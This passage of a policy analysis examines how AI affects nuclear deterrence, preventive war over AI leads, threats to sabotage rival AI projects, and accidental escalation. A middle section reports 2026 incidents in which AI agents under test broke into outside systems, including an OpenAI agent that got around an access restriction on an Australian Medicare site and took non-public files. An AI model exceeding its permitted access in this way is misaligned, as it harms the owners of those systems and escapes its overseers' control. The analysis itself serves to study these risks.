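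Finding submarines takes far more sensors in the open ocean than in a strait. If each sensor can detect a submarine up to 10 kilometres away, 15 would be enough for a line across a strait 300 kilometres wide, but covering 5 million square kilometres of open ocean would take about 16,000. If quieter engines halved the range, that number would rise to 64,000. And a submarine detected in the strait, sailing at 10 kilometres an hour, could be anywhere within 240 kilometres a day later. Horowitz thinks that finding even British and Chinese submarines, which have to pass through known narrow waters, would require so many sensors that progress in batteries and electronics matters as much as progress in AI.

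The danger also differs between countries because some keep fewer missile submarines on patrol than others. Britain normally has one, so an enemy that followed it would have found every British nuclear weapon at sea.

### Being vulnerable and feeling vulnerable

A state's leaders may believe its missiles are vulnerable when they are safe. Suppose an attacker has a 12% chance of destroying all 20 of a defender's launchers, but the defender believes the chance is 82%. The attacker has little reason to strike. But the defender acts on its own estimate, so it may still fire early, disperse its forces or give commanders authority to launch. Geist and Lohn argue that a tracking system therefore "needs only to be perceived as capable to be destabilizing", and that one that nearly works might be even more dangerous than one that works.

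The opposite error is also dangerous. An attacker that tested its software only against ordinary lorries might wrongly believe it could destroy every launcher. The defender might know that its decoys would work but could not prove this without showing the attacker how to recognise them.

Such fears may have changed Russia's nuclear plans. Geist and Lohn write that Moscow once planned to give up its large silo-based missiles and rely on mobile ones. Worry about American tracking of the mobile missiles then seems to have led it to invest in a new silo-based missile, the Sarmat. The Sarmat would probably have to be fired during an attack, before it was destroyed, so Russia's leaders would have little time to decide whether to use it.

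China and Russia also fear a disarming attack with conventional weapons, according to Acton (2018). They worry that they could not deter one because a threat to respond with nuclear weapons might not be credible. A conventional attack would be a more believable threat than a nuclear one, and AI could make it more practical by reducing the number or size of weapons needed.

The side with better sensors may not want to calm these fears, since a frightened rival may give way in a dispute. If both sides want reassurance, Geist and Lohn suggest verifiable agreements to keep certain weapons a minimum distance from mobile launchers. Inspectors could check a cruise missile's location much more easily than an algorithm's quality. Such agreements would work best for weapons that have to be close to their targets, and would not help against a submarine-launched missile that arrives in ten minutes.

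### Why insecure states may take more risks with AI

Horowitz expects the states that are least sure of their ability to retaliate to use AI in the most dangerous ways. Suppose a state believes it has a 95% chance of being able to retaliate after an attack. Automating part of its nuclear forces might raise this to 97% but would add a small yearly risk of an accidental launch, so the state has little to gain. If its chance were 40% and automation could raise it to 80%, the same risk might seem worth taking.

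He names North Korea, Russia and perhaps Pakistan as states that could be tempted in this way. Russia's conventional forces are weaker than those of the United States, and it has been developing Poseidon, a nuclear-armed underwater drone that could wait near an enemy's coast for years. The United States chose to have a crew aboard its new B-21 bomber. The general in charge of American nuclear bombers said in 2016 that he liked having a "man in the loop", particularly for nuclear missions.

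If Horowitz is right, a country that gets better at tracking its rival's missiles may put itself in more danger, because the rival may respond with automation that is more likely to fail. But two countries are weak evidence for this. Russia has a large arsenal and many submarines, so its fear of American missile defences may better explain Poseidon. Insecure states can also respond without AI, either by building more missile silos, as China has done by the hundreds since about 2020, or by delegating launch authority to more people. Horowitz himself treats the link as an open empirical question.

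### What American advantages led to in the Cold War

The United States had large counterforce advantages at several points in the Cold War but never used them. In 1960 Andrew Marshall, an analyst at RAND, wrote that Soviet bombers needed six to eight hours just to load their weapons and were "sitting ducks". The next year, satellite photographs showed that the Soviet Union had few working missiles, and President Kennedy ordered a plan for a first strike. He did not carry it out, even though the crisis over Berlin gave him a reason to consider it.

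Later advantages were less complete. In 1985 President Reagan ordered an urgent programme to find a way of attacking mobile missiles. According to an official history, the goal was to destroy at least 50% to 75% of them. Even if each missile had a 75% chance of being destroyed, independently of the others, the chance of destroying all of a group of 20 would be 0.3%. Long and Green do not claim that an American first strike would have worked at any particular time.

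The Soviet Union responded to its weakness over many years by building more missiles, moving submarines into bastions, and cutting the time it needed to launch its missiles from hours to minutes. A spy ring inside the American navy, which began selling secrets in the late 1960s, helped it learn how exposed its submarines were. Before they learned this, Soviet leaders may have felt little pressure to use their submarines' missiles early, because they did not know that American submarines were following them. Commercial satellites and public boasts about AI make such ignorance less likely today.

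The superpowers never fought a war that tested these advantages. In the 1980s the American navy planned to send submarines into the bastions early in a conventional war. The political scientist Barry Posen criticised the plan at the time, and he discusses its nuclear risks in Filipoff's interview, *Barry Posen on Risking Escalation and Scrutinizing Plans*. Sinking missile submarines with ordinary torpedoes would have weakened the Soviet ability to retaliate, whatever the Americans intended. American intelligence also took more than eight years to recognise that the Soviet navy's main task had become defending those submarines. It could track the boats without understanding their purpose, and better tracking software would not have corrected that mistake.

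### Political aims and technology

Talmadge (2019), in *Emerging technology and intra-war escalation risks*, studied three Cold War cases and found little support for the idea that new technology is the main cause of escalation that would not otherwise happen. In her view, leaders first decide they want to be able to escalate, then look for the means. South Asian Voices' *The People Behind the Guns* describes one of her cases, NATO's 1954 strategy, MC 48. NATO threatened massive nuclear retaliation when its weapons were still too crude to carry out the threat properly. As the weapons improved, its leaders became more cautious.

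South Asian Voices finds a similar pattern between India and Pakistan. Pakistan's operation at Kargil in 1999 followed a plan made before its nuclear tests. In 2019 India bombed a target inside Pakistan even though, as its prime minister later said, it lacked advanced fighter jets. But according to the article, the argument may not fit South Asia completely. The two countries are neighbours, distrust each other deeply and often clash along their border, so a technology that rewards striking first could matter more there than it did between the superpowers.

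Talmadge accepts that technology can contribute to inadvertent escalation, especially if leaders see an advantage in moving first. This is compatible with Schelling's reasoning. Political hostility largely determines how likely an attack seems, and technology helps determine how likely it has to seem before striking first looks sensible. Two friendly states would not fight even if that threshold were 5%, but for two states already in a crisis, a fall in the threshold from 80% to 30% could decide the outcome. Talmadge's cases cannot rule this out, since none of them ended in nuclear war.

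Talmadge's *Assessing the Role of Emerging Technologies in Wartime Nuclear Escalation Risk*, the abstract of a talk on preliminary findings, adds that where technology and escalation were linked, policymakers had usually created the link on purpose. Reagan's 1985 order fits this description, as does Lieber and Press's advice that the United States improve its counterforce weapons because they could deter a war or limit the damage from one. If these capabilities are a deliberate choice, leaders can decide against them.

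Lieber and Press doubt that such restraint would achieve much. The satellites, drones and accurate missiles that can destroy a rival's nuclear forces are largely the same ones that modern armies want for conventional war.

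## Fear of a rival's lead in AI as a motive for preventive war

A state may attack a rival that poses little danger today because it expects the rival to become too strong later. Political scientists call this a preventive attack, whereas a pre-emptive attack responds to a strike that seems imminent. Some German leaders accepted war in 1914 partly because they expected Russia's army and railways to outmatch Germany's by about 1917. Researchers now ask whether a government that expected to lose a race for advanced AI might reason in the same way.

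### Why the rising state cannot promise restraint

Fearon traces preventive war to a commitment problem, since fear of decline alone does not explain it. The rising state would suffer from the fighting too, so it could offer to share its future gains to avoid a war. But once it has become stronger, nothing stops it from demanding better terms, and the declining state knows this in advance.

Suppose states A and B must divide something worth 1 in each of two periods, and a war today would decide both divisions. A would win with probability 0.8 and suffer damage worth 0.2, so war is worth 2 × 0.8 − 0.2 = 1.4 to A. If the states remain at peace, B grows stronger and A's chance of winning falls to 0.2. Fighting would do B damage worth 0.1, so in the second period B will concede at most 0.2 + 0.1 = 0.3. Even if B gives up everything in the first period, peace is worth at most 1 + 0.3 = 1.3 to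 A, so A attacks.

| A's chance of winning in the second period | Most that B will then concede | Most that A can get from peace | Value to A of war now | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.3 | 1.3 | 1.4 | A fights |
| 0.3 | 0.4 | 1.4 | 1.4 | A is indifferent |
| 0.4 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.4 | Peace is possible |

In the first row, both states would prefer a deal that gave A 1.5 over the two periods to a war today. B would keep 0.5, compared with the 0.3 it can expect from that war. But B would have to hand over 0.5 in the second period, when it could do better by fighting. B cannot commit in advance to handing it over, so the deal fails even though both sides agree about the odds.

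Robert Powell's *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006) finds that large, rapid shifts in power can cause several kinds of war. One is a war over something that affects future bargaining power. Taiwan could become the object of such a war because it makes most of the world's advanced AI chips. If power shifts slowly, the rising state has time to make a series of smaller concessions, and the declining state has time to find allies or catch up.

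Uncertainty about the future also weakens the motive for war. Suppose A thinks B's growth may fail, which would leave A's chance of winning at 0.8 and lead B to concede up to 0.9 in the second period. A would then prefer war to the best peace B could offer only if it were more than 83% sure of its own decline.

### What AI would have to change

AI would create this motive only if a leader expected it to give a rival a large advantage quickly, and expected that advantage to last long enough for the rival to use it. The leader would also have to foresee the advantage in time to prevent it.

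The argument that AI could give one state a very large advantage rests on superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than people at nearly all cognitive tasks. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) describes two levels of dominance it might bring. A state with a cyberweapon that could suddenly destroy a rival's critical infrastructure might subdue the rival without overturning nuclear deterrence. A state that could find every submarine and mobile launcher, or shoot down every missile, would have what the paper calls a "strategic monopoly" and could dictate terms to all other states.

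Fearon doubts that a monopoly of this kind is possible. His essay appears in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025). Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI that can do a broad range of important tasks at least as well as people. He argues that a state could cancel a rival's nuclear deterrent only with a first strike that destroyed every weapon or a nearly perfect defence. Neither could be fully tested beforehand, and a rival that lost faith in its missiles could smuggle bombs into the attacker's country instead. North Korea has a tiny economy and 7% of America's population, yet its nuclear weapons make it quite secure against invasion.

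Fearon compares war between states without nuclear weapons to a wrestling match, which the stronger side usually wins. He sees a crisis between nuclear powers as more like an auction, in which each side bids by running a higher risk of nuclear war. The side that cares more can then prevail over the side with better technology. He accepts that AI could help a state seize less vital territory, and that a one-sided advantage in cyberwarfare could greatly strengthen its conventional forces for a while. A leader might therefore have more reason to fear losing a dispute over Taiwan than being conquered.

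Nuclear weapons also make preventive war far more destructive. If the cost to A in the example were 1 instead of 0.2, war today would be worth only 0.6. A would then do better with peace even if its later chance of winning fell to zero, because B would still concede up to 1.1 over the two periods.

Experts disagree about how quickly AI could give one state an advantage over another. Hendrycks and colleagues imagine 10,000 copies of an AI researcher, each working 100 times as fast as a person. If that sped up AI research only tenfold overall, a decade of progress would take a year. In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Miles Brundage expects AI to be able to do most economically valuable computer work by 2027. Karl Mueller, a political scientist at RAND, does not expect AGI before the 2030s, and thinks armed forces and economies will need more than a few years after that to absorb it.

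Advances in AI research take time to become military power. Fearon points out that a brilliant design for a drone swarm still needs factories, and that an armed force must then make thousands of decisions about how to use it. The history of Maven supports his point, since more than eight years passed between its first use in Somalia and its large-scale use against Iran. Cyberweapons may be an exception, because copying software doesn't require a factory.

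Rivals have so far followed the leaders in AI closely. The Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 reasoning model in January 2025, about four months after OpenAI previewed o1, the first well-known model of that type. The research group Epoch AI estimated in early 2026 that Chinese models had trailed the American frontier by about seven months on average since 2023. That lead is short if armed forces need years to exploit it, but it might be long enough if AI began to speed up its own development, because seven months would then mean a much wider gap in ability.

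Mueller suggests that Chinese leaders may be content to let American companies reach AGI first, then steal what they can and try to put it to better use. In that case, an attack on those companies would destroy research that China hoped to copy.

A rival's lead is also hard to see. AGI has no agreed definition, and Hendrycks and colleagues themselves say that there is "no clear finish line" for achieving it. A false rumour of a breakthrough can provoke an attack, even though a real one that nobody outside the laboratory notices cannot. The United States invaded Iraq in 2003 largely because of weapons programmes that Iraq no longer had. Sarah Kreps argues in the collection that the greatest danger is a long period in which states cannot tell how far their rivals have got. She thinks a faster and more open race might be safer because it would shorten that period. Brundage replies in effect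 that speed is itself dangerous because it encourages developers to neglect safety.

### How likely leaders are to attack

Zachary Burdette and Hiwot Demelash of RAND studied three scenarios for preventive attack in *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI* (2025). They think war is unlikely, but that a state would be more likely to attack to preserve its own monopoly on AGI than to stop a rival from getting one.

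In the two-period example, the state that attacks is strong today and expects to weaken. A state with a temporary monopoly on AGI fits that description, and it might expect AI to make its attack more effective. A state that is already behind has more to fear, but it has worse odds in a war now.

Burdette and Demelash, quoted in the newsletter Import AI (2025), think leaders might risk a preventive attack only if they believed that AGI would leave them permanently at the mercy of enemies committed to destroying them. They would also have to believe that force could prevent this without causing a general war that might be just as bad. Many leaders might come to believe one of these things, but an attack requires both.

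*Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, an essay that applies Fearon's theory to superintelligence, argues that there is a significant risk of war before any state develops it. Its conclusion is more alarming than RAND's mainly because it takes the possibility that superintelligence would be decisive more seriously. That possibility is also the usual argument for trying to build superintelligence first, so the argument for racing implies that rivals have good reason to stop the project, by force if necessary.

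Mueller cites Japan's 1941 attack on the United States as a case of a state choosing a disastrous war because it found the alternative intolerable. An American oil embargo was shrinking Japan's reserves, so its navy expected to be weaker each month. American limits on sales of advanced chips could have a similar effect on a government that believed AI would decide its future. The comparison is loose, since a modern state can make or smuggle some chips and can go without them much longer than a navy can go without fuel.

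### A threat to sabotage dangerous projects

Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, wrote "Superintelligence Strategy" with Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang, who then ran Scale AI. They expect states to deter one another from seeking dominance through AI by threatening to sabotage any project that might achieve it. They call this mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. A state might feel threatened because a rival could control a superintelligence or lose control of one.

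| Action against a rival's project | Example | Weakness as a threat |
|---|---|---|
| Spying | Reading an AI company's internal messages | Does no damage by itself |
| Covert sabotage | Corrupting a training run so that the model turns out badly | The rival may blame ordinary faults |
| Open cyberattack | Disabling a data centre's cooling or power | The rival can repair and protect its systems |
| Missile strike | Destroying a data centre | Could start a war |
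| Wider hostilities | Attacking targets unrelated to AI | Hard to limit |

In the two-period example, sabotage could prevent a war by limiting B's growth. If A knew it could keep its later chance of winning at 0.4 instead of 0.2, it would have no reason to fight now, even though B's promise alone could not prevent the war.

Hendrycks and colleagues think this situation already exists, because large AI projects are so hard to protect. No defence can reliably stop hypersonic missiles from hitting an above-ground data centre. Building one underground could take three to five times as long and bring the total cost to several hundred billion dollars, and spies or hackers could still get in.

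Hendrycks and colleagues also recommend ways to keep the threats from causing a war. Governments should tell each other which actions they would take and in what order, and should develop more ways to disable a project without bombs. They should build large data centres away from cities and agree not to fortify the centres, much as the superpowers agreed in 1972 to limit their missile defences. Hendrycks and colleagues say they are not advocating attacks, just as describing mutual assured destruction during the Cold War was not a call for nuclear war.

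### Objections to the sabotage threat

Nuclear deterrence is meant to prevent an act that everyone would recognise, whereas AI development is gradual. A government that trains a slightly better model each month may never take a single step that seems to justify a war. Mueller adds that announcing an exact red line encourages a rival to go right up to it, and that American and Russian leaders have often failed to enforce their red lines in the past decade. Hendrycks and colleagues would focus on specific abilities, above all fully autonomous AI research, instead of AGI. That is a clearer line, but companies already use AI in their research, and outsiders would struggle to tell when people had stopped doing the essential work.

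A state with poor information about its rivals' AI projects could attack the wrong ones. Suppose 2 of 100 large AI projects are dangerous, and a spy agency detects 80% of dangerous projects but also wrongly flags 5% of harmless ones. On average it would flag 1.6 dangerous projects and 4.9 harmless ones, so about three-quarters of the flagged projects would be harmless. To reduce such errors, Hendrycks and colleagues propose inspections by AI software that would report only whether a project complied with an agreement. They call the idea speculative but increasingly plausible.

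Destroying a few buildings might not accomplish much. Burdette and Demelash write that AGI development "does not depend on a few vulnerable and mission-critical nodes", and *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that sabotage would probably slow progress without permanently halting it. A developer can copy a trained model to another site in advance, and researchers keep what they know. Hendrycks and colleagues answer that the most advanced projects need enormous concentrations of chips, and that states could threaten other assets if an AI project were too hard to reach. They also present the standoff as a temporary measure to allow time for verified agreements, after which states might develop superintelligence slowly and under joint supervision. Delay would be enough for that, but threatening other assets makes a dispute over AI more likely to become a war.

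Critics worry most about escalation. *Against racing to AGI* warns that if developers protected their projects well against hackers and spies, only the threat of missile strikes would remain. Hendrycks and colleagues also want better security against thieves and terrorists, but this would remove the milder options. Sabotage that the victim mistakes for a software fault may delay a project, but it cannot make the victim fear more sabotage. To deter a rival, a state has to reveal some of its capabilities, which helps the rival block them.

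Mueller also explains why threatening retaliation in kind may not protect the leading state's AI projects. A state that is behind might gladly lose its own AI industry if its rival lost a better one. The leading state would therefore have to threaten greater harm, but its rival might doubt that it would carry out that threat over a limited or deniable attack. Mueller writes that a government could make such a threat more believable by putting data centres near civilians, but Hendrycks and colleagues recommend keeping them away from civilians for safety.

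Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) gave an early response to the proposal in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, and critics have since offered alternatives. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* calls the proposal compelling but recommends mutual restraint, assurance and resilience instead of threats to attack. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) advise the United States to make its AI industry harder to cripple and to prepare to counter a rival's new weapons, whoever wins the race. A state confident that it could survive second place would have less reason to attack the leader. In the example, such preparations would raise A's later chance of winning without any promise from B.

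Reassuring a rival is harder. Mueller suggests joint research, openness about AI projects, or even deliberately leaving data centres vulnerable, but warns that rivals tend to notice whatever confirms their suspicions. Promises of benefits have the same credibility problem as threats, so he thinks they work best when the benefits continue only as long as both sides behave well.

### Attacks on nuclear programmes

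Hendrycks and colleagues use early nuclear history to show that a rival's rise can make drastic action seem reasonable. They say that the philosopher Bertrand Russell, ordinarily a pacifist, proposed preventive nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union. But in his writings of the time, Russell mostly urged the West to threaten war unless Moscow accepted international control of atomic weapons. This is closer to what Hendrycks and colleagues themselves propose than to a surprise attack.

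The United States had a nuclear monopoly from 1945 to 1949 and did not use it to stop the Soviet programme. It had only 13 bombs in mid-1947, and the Soviet army might have overrun western Europe in response to an attack. American leaders also thought they had more time. Three weeks after the first Soviet test in August 1949, a CIA estimate still gave mid-1953 as the most likely date for the first Soviet bomb. In 1950 the navy secretary, Francis Matthews, publicly suggested starting a war to secure peace, and the government disowned his speech. NSC-68, a secret strategy paper of that year, rejected preventive war because a nuclear strike might not make Moscow surrender and because many Americans would find such a war repugnant.

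In 1963 President Kennedy had an envoy sound out the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, about stopping China's nuclear programme, but Khrushchev was not interested. A State Department study the next year found that a strike would probably delay the programme by only a few years, and that a small Chinese arsenal would change the balance of power little. In September 1964 President Johnson and his advisers decided they would rather let China test a bomb than attack without provocation. China tested one a month later. American analysts had expected a plutonium bomb, but it used enriched uranium, so a strike based on their estimates might have missed the material China used.

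Israel, by contrast, bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor in June 1981, before it had started operating, and a reactor in eastern Syria in September 2007. President George W. Bush had declined to bomb the Syrian site, partly because American intelligence had little confidence that it belonged to a weapons programme.

| Case | What an attack could achieve | What the attacker had to fear |
|---|---|---|
| United States and Soviet Union, 1945–49 | Uncertain, with few bombs and poor knowledge of the sites | Soviet invasion of western Europe |
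| United States and China, 1963–64 | A delay of a few years | A wider war in Asia |
| Israel and Iraq, 1981 | Destruction of one essential reactor | Little, since Iraq was already fighting Iran |
| Israel and Syria, 2007 | Destruction of one essential reactor | Some retaliation, though secrecy let Syria avoid it |

Israel had a single target and a weaker enemy. It also saw a greater danger, because it is small and had fought both states before. In *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace* (2010), Matthew Fuhrmann and Sarah Kreps found that states were more likely to attack or consider attacking a nuclear programme if they had a history of violent conflict with its owner. The United States could tolerate a Chinese bomb because it did not expect the bomb to threaten its survival.

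Even the successful raids had mixed results. Iraq responded to the loss of Osirak with a larger, secret weapons programme, which the 1991 Gulf War interrupted. Syria did not rebuild its reactor, but it fell into civil war four years later. Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025, and eight months later they were at war with Iran again.

An American attack on Chinese AI, or a Chinese attack on American AI, would look much more like the cases in which Washington held back. The targets would be numerous and partly unknown, and destroying them might only delay the rival's progress. Both countries also have nuclear weapons. Of the countries considered for attack in the earlier cases, only the Soviet Union had them, and only after 1949. The analogy is weakest on what the attacker fears, because Johnson's advisers could predict roughly what a few Chinese bombs would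 mean, but nobody can make a comparable estimate for superintelligence. A government that expected permanent subjugation might accept risks that Johnson did not.

### What governments have said

The US government treats leadership in AI as a matter of national security. In his foreword to *America's AI Action Plan* (July 2025), President Trump called it imperative for the country to achieve "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance". A commission that advises Congress on China had already recommended developing AGI through a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project. Xi Jinping told China's Politburo in April 2025 that AI was a strategic technology, and called for self-reliance in chips and software. Such statements are about winning a competition by building more and better technology, but a rival could reasonably take "unchallenged" dominance to mean its own future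 weakness.

No government appears to have publicly threatened force to stop another from developing advanced AI. The most explicit discussion is a September 2026 report by Jacob Stokes, a former White House official at the think tank Center for a New American Security, on what Washington should do if China were about to reach AGI first. According to TechRadar's *Bomb Chinese data centers to prevent development of AGI*, he recommends trying to sabotage the Chinese systems and thinks cyberattacks might not provoke large-scale retaliation. He lists missile and bomb attacks as the final and most dangerous option. Wilkins (2026) reports in *Former Obama Admin Official Says It's Time To Consider Military Strikes* that Stokes also wants the United States to start preparing drills.

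*Military strikes on China's data centers*, an article in the Chinese state-run newspaper Global Times, compared talk of such strikes to terrorism and said that China would not let "this fantasy succeed". It also pointed out that people move between the think tank and the White House, so the ideas could become official policy. The article threatened no specific response and was not a government statement.

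Data centres have already been attacked in wartime. TechRadar reports that Iranian missiles hit some belonging to Amazon's cloud business, AWS, and knocked out systems that American forces were using. Iran was attacking an enemy's equipment, not trying to stop AGI. But the attack showed that a state will treat commercial data centres as military targets, which gives other governments a reason to protect theirs. Rivals may not be able to tell whether a government has fortified a data centre as a precaution against such attacks or as part of a bid for dominance.

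## Actions no leader ordered, and threats that machines carry out

Unlike a preventive attack, accidental escalation doesn't require a leader to decide to attack, and AI is increasing the number of machines that can cause it. Some drones can fly much of a mission without commands from a pilot. AI agents are programs that can carry out long tasks on a computer, including searching websites and writing and running code, without asking for approval at each step. When a drone crosses a border or an AI agent breaks into a foreign network, the affected government has to decide whether it is under attack.

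### Working out whether anyone gave an order

That government would want to know whose machine it was, who controlled it at the time and whether a foreign leader had approved the act. A drone's wreckage may show who built it, but could look much the same whether the drone malfunctioned, was hacked or followed its orders. Computer intrusions are usually harder to trace, because attackers route their traffic through other people's computers. Horowitz writes in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* that outsiders cannot directly observe how autonomous a system is, and that it is difficult to signal that something software did was an accident.

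This problem can arise without AI. On 9 March 2022 India accidentally fired a cruise missile into Pakistan, where it crashed without killing anyone. India took two days to acknowledge the mistake and later dismissed three officers. Pakistan protested but did not retaliate. The two countries were not in a crisis at the time, but if the missile had landed during their fighting in May 2025, Pakistan would have had much more reason to think India had fired it deliberately.

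As machines that act without orders become more common, a government should be less sure that a rival ordered any given intrusion. Suppose that rival governments order 95 of every 100 intrusions into a military network and the other 5 are accidents. A government that treats every intrusion as hostile will be wrong 5% of the time. If accidents rise to 95 while ordered intrusions stay at 95, it will be wrong half the time. But if a government starts to excuse intrusions, a rival spy agency that gets caught can blame a faulty AI agent.

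Defensive software can make the confusion worse. In The Straits Times' *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks*, Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University in Shanghai warns that one country's defensive AI might respond automatically to suspicious activity. The other country might then mistake the response for an attack and retaliate before it understood what had happened.

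| What happens | What state A believes | What state B believes |
|---|---|---|
| An AI agent from A, looking for public data, gets into one of B's military servers | Nothing unusual is happening | A is preparing an attack |
| B's defensive software disables the computers that the agent came from | B has attacked without warning | Its defences have worked |
| A's software responds by cutting off several of B's servers | It has answered an attack | A has now attacked twice |

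By the end, each government believes the other started it, though no person on either side has made a decision. As in the stock market crash of 2010, each program has followed rules that looked sensible to its owner. The worst misunderstanding comes from the second step, when B's software acts outside its own network. If the software had only blocked the agent, A would have had no failure to misinterpret, although the agent could have tried again.

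### AI agents that broke into outside systems in 2026

On 18 June 2026 an OpenAI agent broke into a website that publishes statistics about Medicare, Australia's public health insurance programme. According to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*, OpenAI had told the agent to find information about public spending on medicine, as part of an internal test. The agent lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models. When it was denied access to some of the data, it got around the restriction and retrieved public and non-public files. OpenAI says it found no evidence that the agent had accessed patient records. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) describes the breach as possibly the first known case of an AI agent hacking a government website.

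Australia's government did not notice the breach, and OpenAI took almost two months to notice it. TechRadar's *'This situation is obviously unacceptable'* (2026) puts the total delay before OpenAI told the government at 84 days. Documents released by the Australian parliament, and summarised in Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), show that OpenAI sent its warning to a mailbox meant for tip-offs from the public and that nobody dealt with it until the following afternoon.

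| Stage | Approximate time taken |
|---|---|
| From the breach to its discovery by OpenAI | 54 days |
| From the discovery to OpenAI's email | 30 days |
| From the email to the first check by Australian cybersecurity staff | 36 hours |
| From the email to the prime minister's office | 9 days |
| From the email to the public announcement | 14 days |

OpenAI said it had spent the time between discovery and notification "validating and investigating the facts". The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, complained to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, about the delay. His government began a forensic investigation and set up a taskforce to consider, among other things, whether anyone broke the law. The deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, called the impact "relatively minor", according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*. He also said the agents' contact with three other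 Australian government sites appeared to have been normal use of public information.

In July, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a cybersecurity test. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. According to OpenAI's technical report, the company found only on 20 July that its own agents had probably been responsible. Ten days later Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three organisations during badly configured tests going back to April, as Anadolu Agency reported. The Associated Press reported in September that OpenAI's agents had also probed US government websites over the summer. OpenAI disclosed the probing hours before it paused the training of its latest models. US Senator Josh Hawley opened an inquiry into the Hugging Face breach.

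These were technical failures of a kind that better safeguards could prevent. They matter for relations between states because the companies often took days or months to learn what their own agents had done.

### If the network had belonged to a rival

Australia had good reasons to stay calm. The agent came from a company in an allied country, the company admitted what had happened, and the site held nothing secret. Albanese complained to Altman and treated the breach as a company's failure rather than an attack by the United States.

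Suppose the agent had instead entered a Chinese military network and Chinese officers had detected it the same day. They would have traced it to computers in the United States, perhaps to a company that also works for the Pentagon. If China had asked for an explanation, American officials would have checked with their agencies and denied any involvement. They would have been telling the truth as far as they knew, but the denial would have looked like a lie when OpenAI found the breach eight weeks later.

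The network's purpose would matter a great deal. States often find foreign spies in their computers and seldom respond with force. When the United States discovered in 2020 that Russian intelligence had broken into several of its government departments, it imposed sanctions and expelled diplomats. A single AI agent that read some supply records in peacetime would probably cause a similar dispute.

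An intrusion into nuclear command would be far more alarming, partly because a rival might actually order one. *Out of the Loop* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2025) cites war games that Jacquelyn Schneider, Benjamin Schechter and Rachael Shaffer ran with officers, officials and academics from around the world. Many players who could hack their opponent's nuclear command system did so during a crisis. In one scenario, between 11% and 21% of the groups with this ability went on to launch a nuclear attack. A government that found an intruder in its nuclear network during a crisis would therefore be unwise to assume that a research agent had entered by accident.

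### The spy plane that strayed in October 1962

An accident of this kind happened on 27 October 1962, the most dangerous day of the Cuban missile crisis. Michael Dobbs describes it in *One Minute to Midnight* (2008). Charles Maultsby, an American pilot, flew a U-2 spy plane from Alaska to the North Pole to sample the air for traces of Soviet nuclear tests. The northern lights stopped him from navigating by the stars, and he flew over the Soviet Union by mistake. Soviet fighters took off to intercept him, and American fighters carrying nuclear-armed air-to-air missiles took off from Alaska to protect him. Maultsby realised where he was when he picked up Russian music on his radio, and a navigator on the ground helped him find his way out. He ran out of fuel and glided back to Alaska.

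The next day Nikita Khrushchev wrote to President Kennedy that the Soviet Union could easily have mistaken the plane for a nuclear bomber. Kennedy replied that the pilot had made a serious navigational error. He expressed regret and promised precautions to prevent it from happening again. On the day of Maultsby's flight, Soviet officers in Cuba had also shot down another U-2 without Moscow's permission, killing its pilot. Kennedy's military advisers had planned to bomb the missile site if this happened, but he did not order the strike.

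Both leaders had strong reasons that weekend to believe that an incident was an accident, because each was already looking for a way out of the crisis. The stray plane was also easy to understand, because it was alone, it dropped nothing, and Soviet radar operators could watch it leave. An AI agent in a military network might copy itself to other machines, so its victim could not be sure that it had gone. Maultsby noticed his own mistake and could tell his commanders about it. The American government could explain the flight within a day because it knew whose plane it was and why it had taken off. OpenAI could not have explained its agent's actions until August.

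The outcome still depended partly on luck, because the Soviet fighters could not climb high enough to reach Maultsby. If they had shot him down, or if an American pilot had fired a nuclear missile to save him, the two leaders would have found the incident much harder to contain.

### Fighting with fewer people at risk

A government that sends a drone does not risk a pilot's life, so it may send one to attack or spy where it would not have sent a crewed plane. But losing a drone gives the government less reason to retaliate. In June 2019 Iran shot down a large American surveillance drone near the Strait of Hormuz. President Trump approved strikes in response and then called them off. He said that killing an estimated 150 people would have been out of proportion to the loss of an unmanned aircraft, and that a death on the American side would have made a big difference.

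The political scientist Erik Lin-Greenberg tested this effect in *Wargame of Drones* (2022). He put national security professionals in the same crisis but varied whether the enemy had shot down a drone or a crewed plane. Players who had lost a drone responded with more restraint, which Lin-Greenberg calls "remote-controlled restraint". This is stronger evidence than the 2019 example because only the type of aircraft changed, whereas Trump could have held back for many reasons.

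These games covered what happens after a shootdown, but the risk of war also depends on how often shootdowns happen. Suppose a country loses two crewed planes in a decade and each loss has a 10% chance of starting a war, so the expected number of wars is 0.2. If it switches to drones and loses ten in a decade, each with a 3% chance of starting a war, the expected number rises to 0.3. Drones make war less likely only if they reduce the risk per shootdown by a larger factor than they increase the number of shootdowns.

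Machines may also show commitment less convincingly than soldiers. Britain leads a NATO force in Estonia, and an invader would have to expect to kill British soldiers, which would make it hard for the British government to stay out. A base full of drones would not create the same expectation. In *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020), Yuna Huh Wong and colleagues at RAND similarly suggested that forces without people might reassure allies less. They ran a wargame about a confrontation in East Asia in which both sides had highly autonomous forces, and the speed of these systems led to escalation the players had not intended. Wong and colleagues also suggested that machines would probably be worse than people at understanding signals, especially signals meant to calm a crisis.

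RAND's game is weaker evidence than Lin-Greenberg's because it had no comparison group. The same players might have escalated just as far with ordinary forces. The game is more useful for identifying what could go wrong than for estimating how often it would.

### Not knowing how a rival uses AI

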